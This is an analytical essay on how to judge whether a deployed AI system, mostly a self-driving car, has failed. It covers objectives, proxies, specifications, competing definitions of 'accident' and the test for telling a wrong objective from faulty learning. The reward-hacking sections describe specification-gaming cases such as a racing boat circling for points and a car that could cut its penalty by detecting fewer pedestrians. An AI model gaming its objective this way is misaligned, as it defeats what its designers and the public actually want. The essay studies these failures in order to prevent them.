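# When a deployed AI system counts as having failed: harm to designers' and society's objectives

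## Objectives, specifications and deployed systems

Most people would say that a self-driving car failed if it hit a pedestrian. That judgment presupposes a standard, and a deployed AI system (one that people outside the laboratory use or live alongside) can be judged by several. One is what the car's makers wanted it to do. Another is what they specified in mathematics or code, which may differ from what they wanted. A third is what society wants from cars over the long run, which the makers may have given little thought. A collision can fall short of one of these standards while meeting another, so whether it counts as a failure, and of what kind, depends partly on which standard one applies.

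The designer of a system is whoever decides what it is for and how to build it. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. A company that runs robotaxis on its own software is both, whereas a delivery firm that buys self-driving vans is only a deployer. The user is whoever operates the system or relies on it, such as a robotaxi passenger. A third party, such as a pedestrian, neither built the system nor chose to use it. Engineering vocabulary does not always include third parties. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a widely used engineering standard, names three primary actors in driving: the human user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle. It leaves out pedestrians, which is reasonable for a document about who performs which part of the driving.

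### Objective functions and proxies

An objective function is the formal quantity that a designer trains or programs an AI system to maximise or minimise. Most current systems learn their behaviour from data, and they need such a function to learn. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe it as an expression whose value is large when a model performs badly and small when it performs well. Training then makes many small adjustments to the model's parameters (the numbers that make it up), each meant to lower that value. Engineers also call the objective function a "cost" or "loss" function, or a "reward" function in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. Rewards rise as performance improves, whereas costs fall, but the terms are otherwise roughly equivalent.

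For a car, the function is usually a weighted sum. The one in *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) rewards speed toward the destination. It subtracts a penalty when another road user comes inside a safe margin, which grows with the square of the shortfall. It also subtracts small penalties for jerky or sideways acceleration, a penalty for straying from the intended path, and a large one for moving near the stop line at a red light. *Driving is a Game* (2025) reports a planner with a collision penalty of −1.5, a weight of 0.9 on progress and 0.15 on comfort. In tests, varying the weights had only a minor effect on the planner's performance, but removing whole terms hurt it noticeably, progress most of all. Removing the collision terms did more damage on a second benchmark with more interaction between vehicles, so how much a term seems to matter depends on the traffic in which the designer tests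 it.

Nobody wants low jerk for its own sake. It stands in for a comfortable ride, as distance from other vehicles stands in for safety. Such a stand-in is a proxy: a quantity that a designer can measure, used in place of a goal that is harder to measure. Rudner and Toner's example of a bad one is a résumé-screening tool that Amazon developed. The company wanted high ratings for strong candidates, but it trained the model on the résumés of people it had already hired, so that "similar to past hires" became the proxy for "strong". The model learned to mark down résumés containing words such as "women's". (How far Amazon used the tool in practice is unclear.)

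A proxy can differ from the goal and do no harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper mostly about much larger catastrophes, give a useful account of when the difference matters. Let $\pi$ be a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. Let $G_H(\pi)$ be the expected score of that policy by the stated human standard, and $G_S(\pi)$ its expected score by the specified one. If

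$$G_S(\pi) = aG_H(\pi) + b, \qquad a > 0,$$

with the same $a$ and $b$ for every policy, then both scores rank all policies in the same order, and whatever maximises one maximises the other. The numbers differ and nothing goes wrong. A defect appears when some policy that maximises $G_S$ lies outside $\Pi_H$, the set of policies that people would accept:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} G_S(\pi) \not\subseteq \Pi_H.$$

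Even then the deployed system may never choose that policy, because it learned something else or because a safeguard blocks it.

Sienicki and Sienicki also bound the loss that a small error in the proxy can cause. Suppose that the two scores share a scale and differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every policy. Then the policy that looks best by $G_S$ falls short of the best policy by $G_H$ by at most $2\varepsilon$, because the proxy can overrate the first by at most $\varepsilon$ and underrate the second by at most $\varepsilon$. The bound requires the scores to be close for every policy, but a designer checks a proxy on examples, and optimisation may lead to policies unlike any of those examples, where the error can be far larger. The bound also doesn't help if $G_H$ itself leaves out something critical, which is a real concern when the designer's standard takes no account of the pedestrian.

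### Ideal, design and revealed specification

A specification is everything that states what a system should do: objective functions, rules, requirements, and assumptions about where it will operate. Writers define its scope differently. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) includes the training environment and even the learning algorithm, while Rudner and Toner restrict themselves mainly to the objective. *The Missing Layer* (2026) found no widely adopted typology of specifications in AI.

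Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini drew a widely used distinction between three kinds of specification in the first post on DeepMind's safety research blog, which Vika (2018) announced that September in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is what the designer writes down and builds in, and the revealed specification is what the system's behaviour shows once it is running.

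Someone who tells a human driver to "keep to the speed limit" means much more than those words. They want the driver to stay at or below the posted limit, go slower in fog or outside a school when children are leaving, and avoid braking hard the moment a lower limit begins. This full set of wishes is the ideal specification, and probably nobody could write all of it out.

For a design specification, *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) has a convenient example. Among the terms of its driving reward is this one:

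$$R_{\text{speed}} = \begin{cases} -0.1 & \text{if } |v| > v_{\text{limit}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The penalty for speeding is the same at 1 km/h over the limit as at 40. Other terms in the paper discourage reckless speed, such as a collision penalty that grows with the car's velocity. But suppose a careless designer used only the speeding penalty, added a reward of 0.02 for every metre of progress, and scored the car once a second. At a limit of 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, a law-abiding car would receive 0.28 each second. At 20 metres per second it would receive 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. The car would receive even more at higher speeds, because the penalty never rises.

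The revealed specification is how the car actually behaves on the road. If the car has learned this objective well, it will speed whenever the gain outweighs the small penalty, because the design specification departs from the ideal one. A car with a sensible penalty might also speed because its camera mistook a 30 sign for an 80. In that case, the car's behaviour departs from the design specification. An observer on the pavement would see the same speeding in both cases.

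Neither gap is unique to machine learning, or even to software, as the safety engineer Alexander noted in *AI and safety* (2018), a mailing-list message sent soon after DeepMind's post. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) gives an example from ordinary programming, an experiment in which fifty-two programmers independently automated simple speed limits. When run on the same real-world driving data, their programs issued markedly different numbers and kinds of citations. A broader instruction such as "drive safely" must leave much more open to interpretation.

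Some recent work uses a language model for the translation. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the model receives a scenario and a wish in ordinary words and restates the intended behaviour in a paragraph. It then sets the weight of each term in the car's cost function to a whole number from 0 to 10, adjusts some finer numerical parameters, and explains the changes in plain language. This makes the step from ideal to design unusually visible. It also shows the limit of that step, since adjusting the available terms and parameters cannot add a part of the wish that none of them captures.

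Systems engineers have two older terms for checking these relations, verification and validation. The glossary of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines verification as checking whether a system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"). Validation is checking whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of "the user, developer, or society" ("did I build the right system?"). The needs of these groups can differ. Rudner and Toner tie the ideal specification to the designer's desires and accept that a designer may be indifferent to harm, so a system could match its ideal specification exactly and still hurt people.

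### How an automated driving system works

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within set conditions. Traditional descriptions divide its work into stages. AI Engineer's account of a 2025 talk on Waymo's robotaxis lists perception (understanding the current scene), prediction (forecasting how it will change) and planning (choosing turns, acceleration and steering). The last stage, control, carries out the plan through the steering, motor and brakes.

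Suppose a woman steps off the kerb in front of a self-driving car. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) detect an object, and perception locates it and classifies it as a pedestrian. Prediction estimates that she will be in the car's lane in two seconds. Planning compares possible ways to swerve or brake and selects braking, and control applies the brakes. A mistake at any of these stages can cause the car to hit her.

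Engineers once built these stages as separate modules, with much of the logic written by hand. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes the industry's move since then towards large neural networks. Waymo, Tesla and Wayve all train "end to end", which means that training uses errors in the final driving decision to adjust the whole network. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said one reason was that the company had found that "codifying human values was really difficult". Waymo has kept more internal structure. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component fuses the sensor data into objects, another interprets strange scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead, and a decoder uses both to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's own trajectory.

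Objectives enter such a system at several points. During training on recorded driving, the score depends on how well the network predicts what the recorded driver did. In simulation, reinforcement learning rewards and penalizes the car's own actions. Waymo also runs a separate model, the Critic, which flags poor driving for correction. The company decides what counts as poor, and it tunes the Critic for safety and legal compliance but also for smooth turns and comfortable braking.

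Explicit rules apply while the car is on the road. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer uses AI, but traffic laws come from outside the training process. The car therefore has no single formula for its objective that an investigator could look up after a crash.

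Companies disagree about how much of this explicit checking a car needs. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios, for *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing systems in which a network goes directly from sensor data to steering commands. Waymo has an interest in this dispute, because the standards it recommends would favour its own head start, and Understanding AI suspects that the real differences are smaller than either side admits. Still, the choice affects how easily investigators can examine a failure. They can check a trajectory against a limit that a designer has written down, but if the limit exists only as a tendency in a trained network, they have to work back from training data, rewards and behaviour.

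Driver assistance differs from automated driving, even when much of the technology is the same. SAE International's taxonomy runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. Levels 1 and 2 are "driver support", in which the system may steer or manage speed but a human must supervise. At Levels 3 to 5, the system performs the complete driving task while engaged, and SAE calls only these systems automated driving systems. The levels depend on the roles the design assigns to the human and the system, regardless of what either actually does, so a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver. The specification of an assistance feature therefore assumes that an attentive person is behind the wheel, and that assumption can be wrong, just as a formula can.

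Governments have started to write their own requirements. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposal for the technical regulation requires manufacturers to document a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. It also sets up monitoring and reporting after deployment. Manufacturers can therefore check their designs against written requirements that cover part of what society wants from these cars.

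### Two senses of "specification failure"

In the narrow sense, a specification failure is harm caused by a wrong or incomplete stated objective or requirement. In the broad sense, it is any unintended behaviour of a deployed system that harms the objectives of its designer or of society, whatever the cause.

*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) uses a definition close to the narrow sense: a system has a specification problem if it achieves exactly the goals it was given but does damage, or something else, that its designer neither foresaw nor wanted. Specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, also fits this sense. Their everyday example is a student who copies another's homework to get the right answers. An overview from CSET, a research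 centre at Georgetown University, is closer to the broad sense. It defines specification as ensuring that a system's behaviour aligns with the designer's intentions, but it treats robustness in unfamiliar settings as a separate category and does not include society's objectives.

Suppose each of the two speeding cars injures somebody. The car with the flat penalty is a specification failure in both senses. The car that misread the sign is one only in the broad sense, if its requirements were sound and its camera fell short of them.

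## Accidents as departures from what the designer wanted

The term "accident" is close in meaning to the broad sense of specification failure. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set much of the field's early research agenda, Amodei, Olah and colleagues defined an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" by an AI system in real use that "may emerge from poor design". Public discussion at the time focused on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, and the researchers wanted to study the same kind of mistake in ordinary machine learning. In one of their examples, an office cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.

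### Two wordings of one definition

A few pages later, Amodei and colleagues describe an accident in different words. A human designer has an objective or task in mind, "perhaps informally specified", but the system that people build and deploy for it produces "harmful and unexpected results". This description and the first one give different answers in some cases, though it would be unfair to expect a perfect match, since they call this one very broad.

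The first wording is about behaviour and the second is about results. Suppose a robotaxi brakes gently for a pedestrian, as its designers wanted, and a cyclist following too closely runs into the back of it. The first wording doesn't apply because the car behaved as intended, but the second arguably does because the result was harmful and unexpected.

"Unintended" and "unexpected" also differ, because people often expect things that they don't intend. A company that sells a car knowing that it brakes too late to avoid cats expects some cats to die but doesn't intend it. Those deaths are accidents if the definition uses "unintended" but not, on a plain reading, if it uses "unexpected".

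Finally, only the first wording mentions poor design. If a brake hose bursts because the supplier used bad rubber, the car produces a harmful and unexpected result even though its design may be sound. A longer variant in the paper's introduction excludes the burst hose because it limits the causes to a wrong objective function, carelessness about the learning process, and other implementation errors related to machine learning. A later section explains how to tell these causes apart.

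### Not aimed at, not foreseen, or accepted

"Unintended" can mean that nobody aimed at the harm, or that nobody foresaw it. Suppose an engineering team finds that its car brakes hard for plastic bags. The team raises the confidence the software needs before braking, which prevents many sudden stops. The change will also delay braking for a few real pedestrians, and the team estimates that it will cause one extra injury for every ten million kilometres. The team decides that this is tolerable and releases the update. Nobody aimed at the injuries that follow, but the team foresaw them and accepted them in exchange for fewer sudden stops.

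In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) started an argument about whether a foreseeable side effect counts as an accident. He was writing about human extinction ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), but the point also applies to traffic. He asked one commenter whether to "intend" an outcome meant to seek it, or only to know or be able to predict that it would follow. His own view was that "A known side-effect is not an accident." He thought that using the word excused developers who should have known better.

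Several of Krueger's readers disagreed. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes mentioned the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, which assigned plenty of blame, and imagined a driver who shuts his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and "accidentally" drives through the front door of IKEA. Olivier Coutu agreed with Krueger, noting that road-safety specialists are giving up the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault. Much of this disagreement is about connotation, and Byrnes seems right that in everyday English someone can be to blame for an accident. The remaining question is whether knowing about a harm in advance makes it intended.

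Amodei and colleagues don't settle whether a harm that the designer predicted can count as an accident. They do count a predictable harm as one: in their example, a cleaning robot that has never seen a pet tries to wash one with soap, "leading to predictably bad results". But a harm can be predictable without anyone having predicted it. They also note that a designer who is worried about the robot breaking a vase can simply penalise it for doing so, but they don't discuss a designer who has this worry and leaves the penalty out anyway.

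It is also unclear what designers must foresee for an injury to count as "expected". The braking team expected about one injury per ten million kilometres, but it did not expect this man to be hurt on this corner. If forecasting the rate is enough, a company with a large fleet can hardly ever have an accident, because it can forecast its collisions. If designers must foresee the particular event, practically every collision is unexpected, so the word "unexpected" excludes almost none of them.

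Reading "unintended" as "not aimed at" avoids the problem and is probably the most workable reading for sorting events. Calling the injury an accident then leaves open whether the team was right to accept the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki use "accidental" in much this way. They apply it to unintended harm and add that such harm need not be random or involve a malfunction in every component, since a system can carry out its task well and still produce consequences that its designers tried to avoid.

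### Poor design and what emerges from it

Some harmful behaviour follows directly from a design choice. For example, anyone can work out from the reward function in the previous section that a flat speeding penalty will lead the car to speed. Other harmful behaviour appears only when a system interacts with people or other systems. Suppose two robotaxis from different companies arrive at opposite ends of a narrow bridge. Each gives way to the other, so neither moves. An ambulance behind one of them is delayed for four minutes, and the patient dies.

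*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods from safety engineering that would treat the bridge very differently. In failure mode and effects analysis, an engineer goes through a system component by component, lists the ways each can fail, and rates every failure for severity, likelihood and the chance of detecting it, which produces a priority number. An engineer who applied this method to either robotaxi could easily find nothing wrong, because no component failed. System theoretic process analysis starts from the interactions between components and the feedback between the engineered system and its surroundings. The engineer models these as control loops and looks for unsafe control actions, which could include giving way to a vehicle that is also giving way.

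The deadlock was a result of poor design if a designer's job includes planning how the car will interact with other companies' cars. But there may be harms that no reasonable amount of care would have prevented. Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, which Gabriel and colleagues also discuss, holds that multiple unexpected failures are unavoidable in systems as complex as those that modern societies run. They cite an argument that AI systems are prone to such accidents because they are complex and opaque, interact quickly, and are built by designers who have competing objectives and are often in a race. If that is right, a strict reading of "poor design" would exclude such accidents.

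*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the opposite assumption, that accidents happen even though developers have good intentions and follow reasonable safety practices. It compares them to the loss of the Mariner 1 spacecraft, which was caused by a single missing hyphen. Taken literally, the two definitions have little overlap, because one requires poor design and the other requires reasonable safety practices.

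Hindsight makes "poor" harder still to apply, since any design that has just hurt someone looks poor. A weaker reading seems more useful, on which a design was poor if some feasible change to it would have prevented the harm. The bridge deadlock meets that condition, because a rule for breaking ties would have prevented it. The burst hose meets it only if a backup brake circuit was practical. Calling a design poor in this sense means that engineers have something to change, whether or not anyone deserves blame.

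### Harm without a definition

Amodei and colleagues never define "harmful". Their examples include a broken vase, an overloaded power grid, a wrong medical diagnosis and offensive text. They come closest to a principle when they discuss side effects. They write that people's real concern is to avoid negative externalities, meaning bad effects on others, and that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes. This suggests that a harm is a setback to anyone's interests, not only the designer's.

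The definition supports that reading because it requires behaviour to be both unintended and harmful. If "harmful" meant only "contrary to what the designer wanted", it would add little to "unintended". In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) report that safety science has traditionally counted damage to human health, property and the environment as harm, with an emphasis on direct and often physical injury. They argue that writers on AI have since stretched "safety" to include systemic injustice, existential risk and milder harms to mental wellbeing. A fractured skull is a harm by either standard. A later section discusses harder cases and what to compare an outcome with.

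### Whose intention counts

The definition assumes a designer with an intention, but a car has hundreds of designers, and they can want different things. Suppose the engineers of a delivery van want it to leave wide gaps around cyclists, while the product manager wants shorter journeys because the sales team has promised them. A retailer then buys the vans and sets a delivery schedule that they can meet only by overtaking at every chance. If a van clips a cyclist's handlebar while overtaking, it has departed from what the engineers wanted, but it was driving roughly as the product manager and the retailer had asked.

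Gabriel and colleagues point out that developers usually want a system to serve its users but have other goals too, such as profit for a company or national priorities for a state. When these goals differ, whether a behaviour was intended is better judged by finding the decision that produced it and asking what the people with authority over that decision were aiming at. If it were enough for anybody involved to have wanted the behaviour, a single reckless manager could make a whole company's accident count as intended, while a rule that everybody must have wanted it would almost never be met. If the manager overrode the engineers and narrowed the gaps, the close passes were intended and the collision was not. If the retailer found a hidden setting and changed it, the intention that matters is the deployer's, and the original designers may have had no part in it.

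Some recent work uses the user's intentions as the standard instead of the designer's. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studies computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate a computer on somebody's behalf. It defines an unintended behaviour as unsafe, goal-directed action that departs from the user's intentions even though the instructions were innocent and nobody was manipulating the agent. This definition makes sense for a program that handles one person's files, but it would give odd results for a robotaxi. A passenger who is late for a flight may be pleased when the car squeezes past a cyclist, who is neither user nor designer, even if the company that built the car didn't want it to.

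Amodei and colleagues clearly count wishes that nobody voiced as part of the designer's objective. They allow an objective to be informal, and say that designers should often have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". Probably no one at the cleaning-robot company ever said that the robot should spare the vases. But if unvoiced wishes count, a company can claim after any disaster that it had always wanted the opposite. One check is to ask what the designers would have said if someone had asked them about the case beforehand. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* similarly instructs reviewers to work out what the user could reasonably have expected from the request, since they aren't the user themselves.

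Even that check fails if the designer didn't care at all. Gabriel and colleagues describe accident risks as arising when AI systems "do something different from what their designers intended". A designer who is indifferent to pedestrians has no intention about them that the car could depart from. An injury to one is still unintended, in that nobody aimed at it, but it isn't contrary to anything the designer wanted. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe have criticised the 2016 definition for tying safety so closely to the designer's wishes, as a later section explains.

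### Four driving cases

Suppose a robotaxi mistakes a reflection on a wet road for a lane marking and drifts briefly into the oncoming lane, which is empty because it is four in the morning. The behaviour was unintended and a better design would have prevented it, but nobody was harmed, so it was not an accident under either wording. An engineer would still want to know about it, because the same drift in afternoon traffic could kill several people. Definitions based on risk handle this case better. Fearnley and Habli explain that the dominant definition in safety science treats safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. A car that drifts into the oncoming lane poses such a risk even if the lane happens to be empty.

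In the second case, a security firm builds a self-driving patrol car that knocks trespassers down, and it breaks a man's leg. The harm is intended, so it is not an accident. Amodei and colleagues would call it abuse, which they list separately from accidents, along with security, privacy and fairness. A milder version is harder to classify. The firm only wants the car to frighten people by driving at them and stopping short, but a man breaks his wrist jumping out of the way. The first wording excludes this injury because the car behaved as intended, while the second includes it if the firm didn't expect anyone to be hurt.

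In the third case, an engineer runs simulations and predicts that a car will brake too late for children who ride scooters out from between parked vans. Her manager reads the report, decides that a fix would delay the launch by two months, and overrules her. In the first summer, a car hits a child. Nobody intended this, and a feasible change would have prevented it, so under the first wording it is an accident. Under the second, the answer depends largely on whose expectations count. The engineer expected it. The manager may have thought her simulations were wrong, or may have believed them and gone ahead. If he believed them, Krueger would not call the collision an accident. But John Wentworth, another participant in that discussion, wrote that he associates the word with obvious risks that nobody mitigated, and that industrial accidents usually happen that way. Either way, it would be strange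 if a company could make a harm count as "unexpected" by keeping the report from the manager.

In the last case, the owner of a self-parking car fits a bicycle rack that covers the rear sensors, which the manual forbids, and the car reverses into a neighbour. Its designers can fairly say that the car would have stopped if the owner had followed the instructions. But *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that under ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard for writing safety requirements, designers should anticipate "reasonably foreseeable misuse" arising from predictable human behaviour. People often put bicycle racks on cars. A car that can't detect that its sensors are blocked, and reverses anyway, is poorly designed by that standard, and the collision is an accident. If the owner had instead unscrewed the sensors and sold them, the designers would have a much better defence. Gabriel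 and colleagues would count even the bicycle rack as misuse, because their category includes unintentional misuse. The case is therefore both an accident and misuse, which is consistent with their warning that their categories may overlap.

### Defining safety by harm alone

The patrol car and the delivery van suggest a simpler approach, which is to ask only about harm and ignore what anyone intended. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a definition of this kind for the research field. On their "Safety Conception", a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems.

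They use conceptual engineering, which means asking what concept of AI safety it would be best to have rather than how people currently use the term. They judge each candidate by whether it explains why the field's standard research programmes belong together and whether using it would help to reduce harm. They compare their own candidate with two narrower ones. One limits AI safety to catastrophic risks from future systems, and the other treats it as a branch of safety engineering.

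On the first purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that each narrower concept leaves out work that plainly belongs. For example, research on how to interpret neural networks mostly concerns present systems and has no special link with catastrophe, and philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power isn't engineering, but both aim to prevent harm. On the second purpose, they imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the concepts. They argue that the community that ranks projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent should do best, since the others automatically demote some useful projects and ignore some useful experts. They conclude more generally that any other way of setting priorities is likely to be less effective.

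They don't object to the word "unintended", and they even quote the 2016 definition as an example of something like their own view. Yet "unintended" is a restriction, so if the general argument is sound, it applies here too. A field confined to unintended harm would give lower priority to research on how to stop people from building the patrol car. One of their own examples also illustrates the problem. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training data. Hate speech in reply to an innocent question is an accident in the 2016 sense, while bomb instructions for a would-be bomber are misuse. Filtering the training data would help with both, and sorting them by intention could hide that.

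The second half of the argument is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that a community can correctly rank projects by how much harm they will prevent. A community that did so would of course prevent the most harm. But real researchers estimate such things badly, and a group with a narrower remit may do more good because it knows its subject better. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer one related worry, that catastrophic risks would lose attention, by arguing that work on them would keep its priority if it deserved it on the merits, but this still assumes that the community can judge the merits.

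Defining a field also differs from classifying an event, just as a hospital treats every illness but its doctors still distinguish an infection from a poisoning. Harm alone would be a poor test of whether a particular car had failed. If a man throws himself in front of a robotaxi that brakes as hard as physics allows, he is hurt and an AI system was involved, but it is hard to see any fault in the car or its designers. Safety science avoids this problem with the word "unacceptable", but that also requires a standard beyond harm, because someone must judge how much risk is tolerable.

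### The case for keeping intention

A definition published a month after Harding and Kirk-Giannini's paper keeps the word "unintended". In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define a safe AI system as one that does not cause "unintended harmful outcomes" for people, institutions or the environment, even when there is uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They define AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on the system. They separate the two because each needs different tools.

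They illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob computes it again, and if the numbers differ, he knows something went wrong. A checksum is useless against an eavesdropper named Eve, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. Against Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Bob may receive the same garbled message in both cases, but the fix depends on whether someone garbled it on purpose. For cars, Lin and colleagues contrast a sudden downpour that confuses perception with a hacker who fakes GPS signals or disables the brakes. Training on more rainy footage would help with the downpour but not with the hacker.

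Defining accidents this way also helps with communication. In the discussion under Krueger's post, Byrnes said that newcomers tend to assume that any talk of AI disaster must be about villains, even after many corrections. He wanted a way to say that the people who switched the system on did not want the bad outcome. Rob Bensinger added that cases where someone tries to use AI for a bad end but can't control it also count as accidents, because what the person wanted made no difference to what happened. By that reasoning, if the patrol car runs down the firm's own night guard, that is an accident even though the firm was using the car for a bad end.

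Whether anyone intended harm is only a rough guide to what needs fixing, however. A hacker who takes over a car and crashes it causes both a security breach and a safety failure, as Lin and colleagues accept. In the case of the overruled engineer, nobody meant any harm, so calling it an accident leads investigators to examine the braking software. They should also ask why one manager could launch the car despite a written warning. Krueger objected to the term "accident" largely because he feared it leads people to think that developers just need to be more careful, when the incentives around them push towards less caution. GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI* similarly recommends adding a "structural perspective" to accidents and misuse, which considers how a technology and its surroundings shape each other.

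Unlike the 2016 definition, the 2025 one also doesn't mention a designer or poor design, so we can apply it without deciding whether the bridge deadlock was anyone's mistake. It describes a lasting property of a system rather than a single event, so the robotaxi that drifted across an empty lane is evidence of a lack of safety even though it caused no harm. But Lin and colleagues don't say whose intentions make an outcome unintended. They refer only to "human intent and values", which doesn't help when the engineers, the manager and the retailer disagree.

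The patrol car is the most awkward case for them. The broken leg doesn't count against the car's safety as they define it, because it was intended, or against its security, because nobody attacked the car. Elsewhere in the paper they place deliberate misuse under security, but their examples are of outsiders who exploit a system, and here the firm that built the car is using it for its intended purpose.

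## Telling a wrong objective from faulty learning or faulty engineering

To prevent the next accident, an engineer needs to know which part of the system to change. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where in the process things went wrong and found three sources.

The designer may have written the wrong objective function, or may know the right one but find it impractical to evaluate often. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones. It could ask people whether they had lost something, but it can't ask about every object, so it has to extrapolate from a few answers and may do so badly. Finally, the objective may be right but the system may have learned it badly because the training data were too few or poorly chosen, or the model was too simple.

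Amodei and colleagues describe a wrong objective as one that leads to harm when a system maximises it, "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". In what we can call the perfect-learning test, we suppose that the system had learned perfectly from unlimited data and check whether maximising the stated objective would still do harm. If it would, the objective is wrong; otherwise, the fault is in the learning or somewhere else in the engineering. After perfect learning, the car described earlier with the flat penalty would speed even more reliably, but the car that misread a 30 sign as an 80 would slow down.

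When an objective takes too much time or money to check often, a failure can come from either a wrong objective or faulty learning. If the designers trained a cleaning robot on an easier substitute, such as whether any dirt is visible, perfect learning might only make it better at hiding dirt, so the objective is wrong. If they trained it on infrequent but accurate checks of the real objective, more checks would solve the problem, so the learning is at fault.

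### Side effects and reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues describe two common ways for a designer to end up with a wrong objective. The first, a negative side effect, occurs when the objective covers one task and leaves out the rest of the world, as when the cleaning robot breaks a vase. A penalty for breaking vases would solve that problem, but a robot could damage many other things in an office, and it may not be feasible to list them all. Penalising every change to the room doesn't work either, because the robot would try to stop people from changing anything.

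Robotaxis have had a side effect of this kind. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, discuss cars in San Francisco that stopped where they were, to avoid the risk of a crash, and got in the way of emergency crews. The city's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of interference, and the fire department later put the number at 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these delays hurt someone, but they took up the crews' time and attention. If an objective penalises collisions and attaches no cost to blocking a fire engine, stopping is the best thing a car can do whenever it is unsure, and better learning won't change that. (The companies may have included such a cost and set it too low, which would also be a wrong objective.)

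Reward hacking is essentially the specification gaming described earlier. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn that reward by closing its eyes. Krakovna and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which the designers rewarded the boat for hitting green blocks along the course. The boat learned to circle, hitting the same blocks repeatedly, instead of finishing the race. In another of their examples, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, so it turned the red brick upside down instead of stacking it.

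Amodei and colleagues think that wrong objectives have general causes and are more than slips by individual designers. One cause is that a system sees only part of its surroundings, so the designer has to base its reward on what it sees. Another is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. A robot that cleans more usually uses more bleach, but if the designer rewards it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Similarly, suppose designers penalise a self-driving car whenever its own perception system detects a pedestrian within a metre, and they train perception and driving together. The car could lower the penalty by giving people more room or by detecting fewer of them.

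Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight mistake in the objective, while a poorer one might find a solution closer to what the designer wanted. Better learning therefore tends to increase the harm from a wrong objective and reduce the harm from faulty learning, so engineers can run a rough version of the perfect-learning test by training the system for longer on more data and checking whether the harm grows or shrinks. This version is rough because some systems get worse before they get better.

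### Four cars that do not brake

Suppose a car detects something in its lane and has to decide whether to brake. Let $p$ be the probability that the object is a person, $C$ the cost of hitting a person, and $F$ the cost of braking for nothing. For simplicity, assume that braking always prevents the collision and that driving over anything else costs nothing. Then the expected cost of carrying on is $pC$, and the expected cost of braking is $(1-p)F$. The car brakes when

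$$pC > (1-p)F, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{F}{C+F}.$$

Suppose the right costs are $C = 1000$ and $F = 10$. The threshold is 10/1010, or about 0.01, so the car brakes for anything with more than about a 1 in 100 chance of being a person. If the designers wrongly set $C$ at 50, the threshold rises to 10/60, or about 0.17.

Now suppose the sensor evidence gives a 0.05 chance that an object ahead is a person. With the right costs, the expected cost is 50 for carrying on and 9.5 for braking, so the car should brake. With $C = 50$, the expected cost of carrying on is only 2.5, so the car carries on and hits a pedestrian. The wrong objective caused this failure, because the car's perception was as good as the evidence allowed and unlimited data would not have helped.

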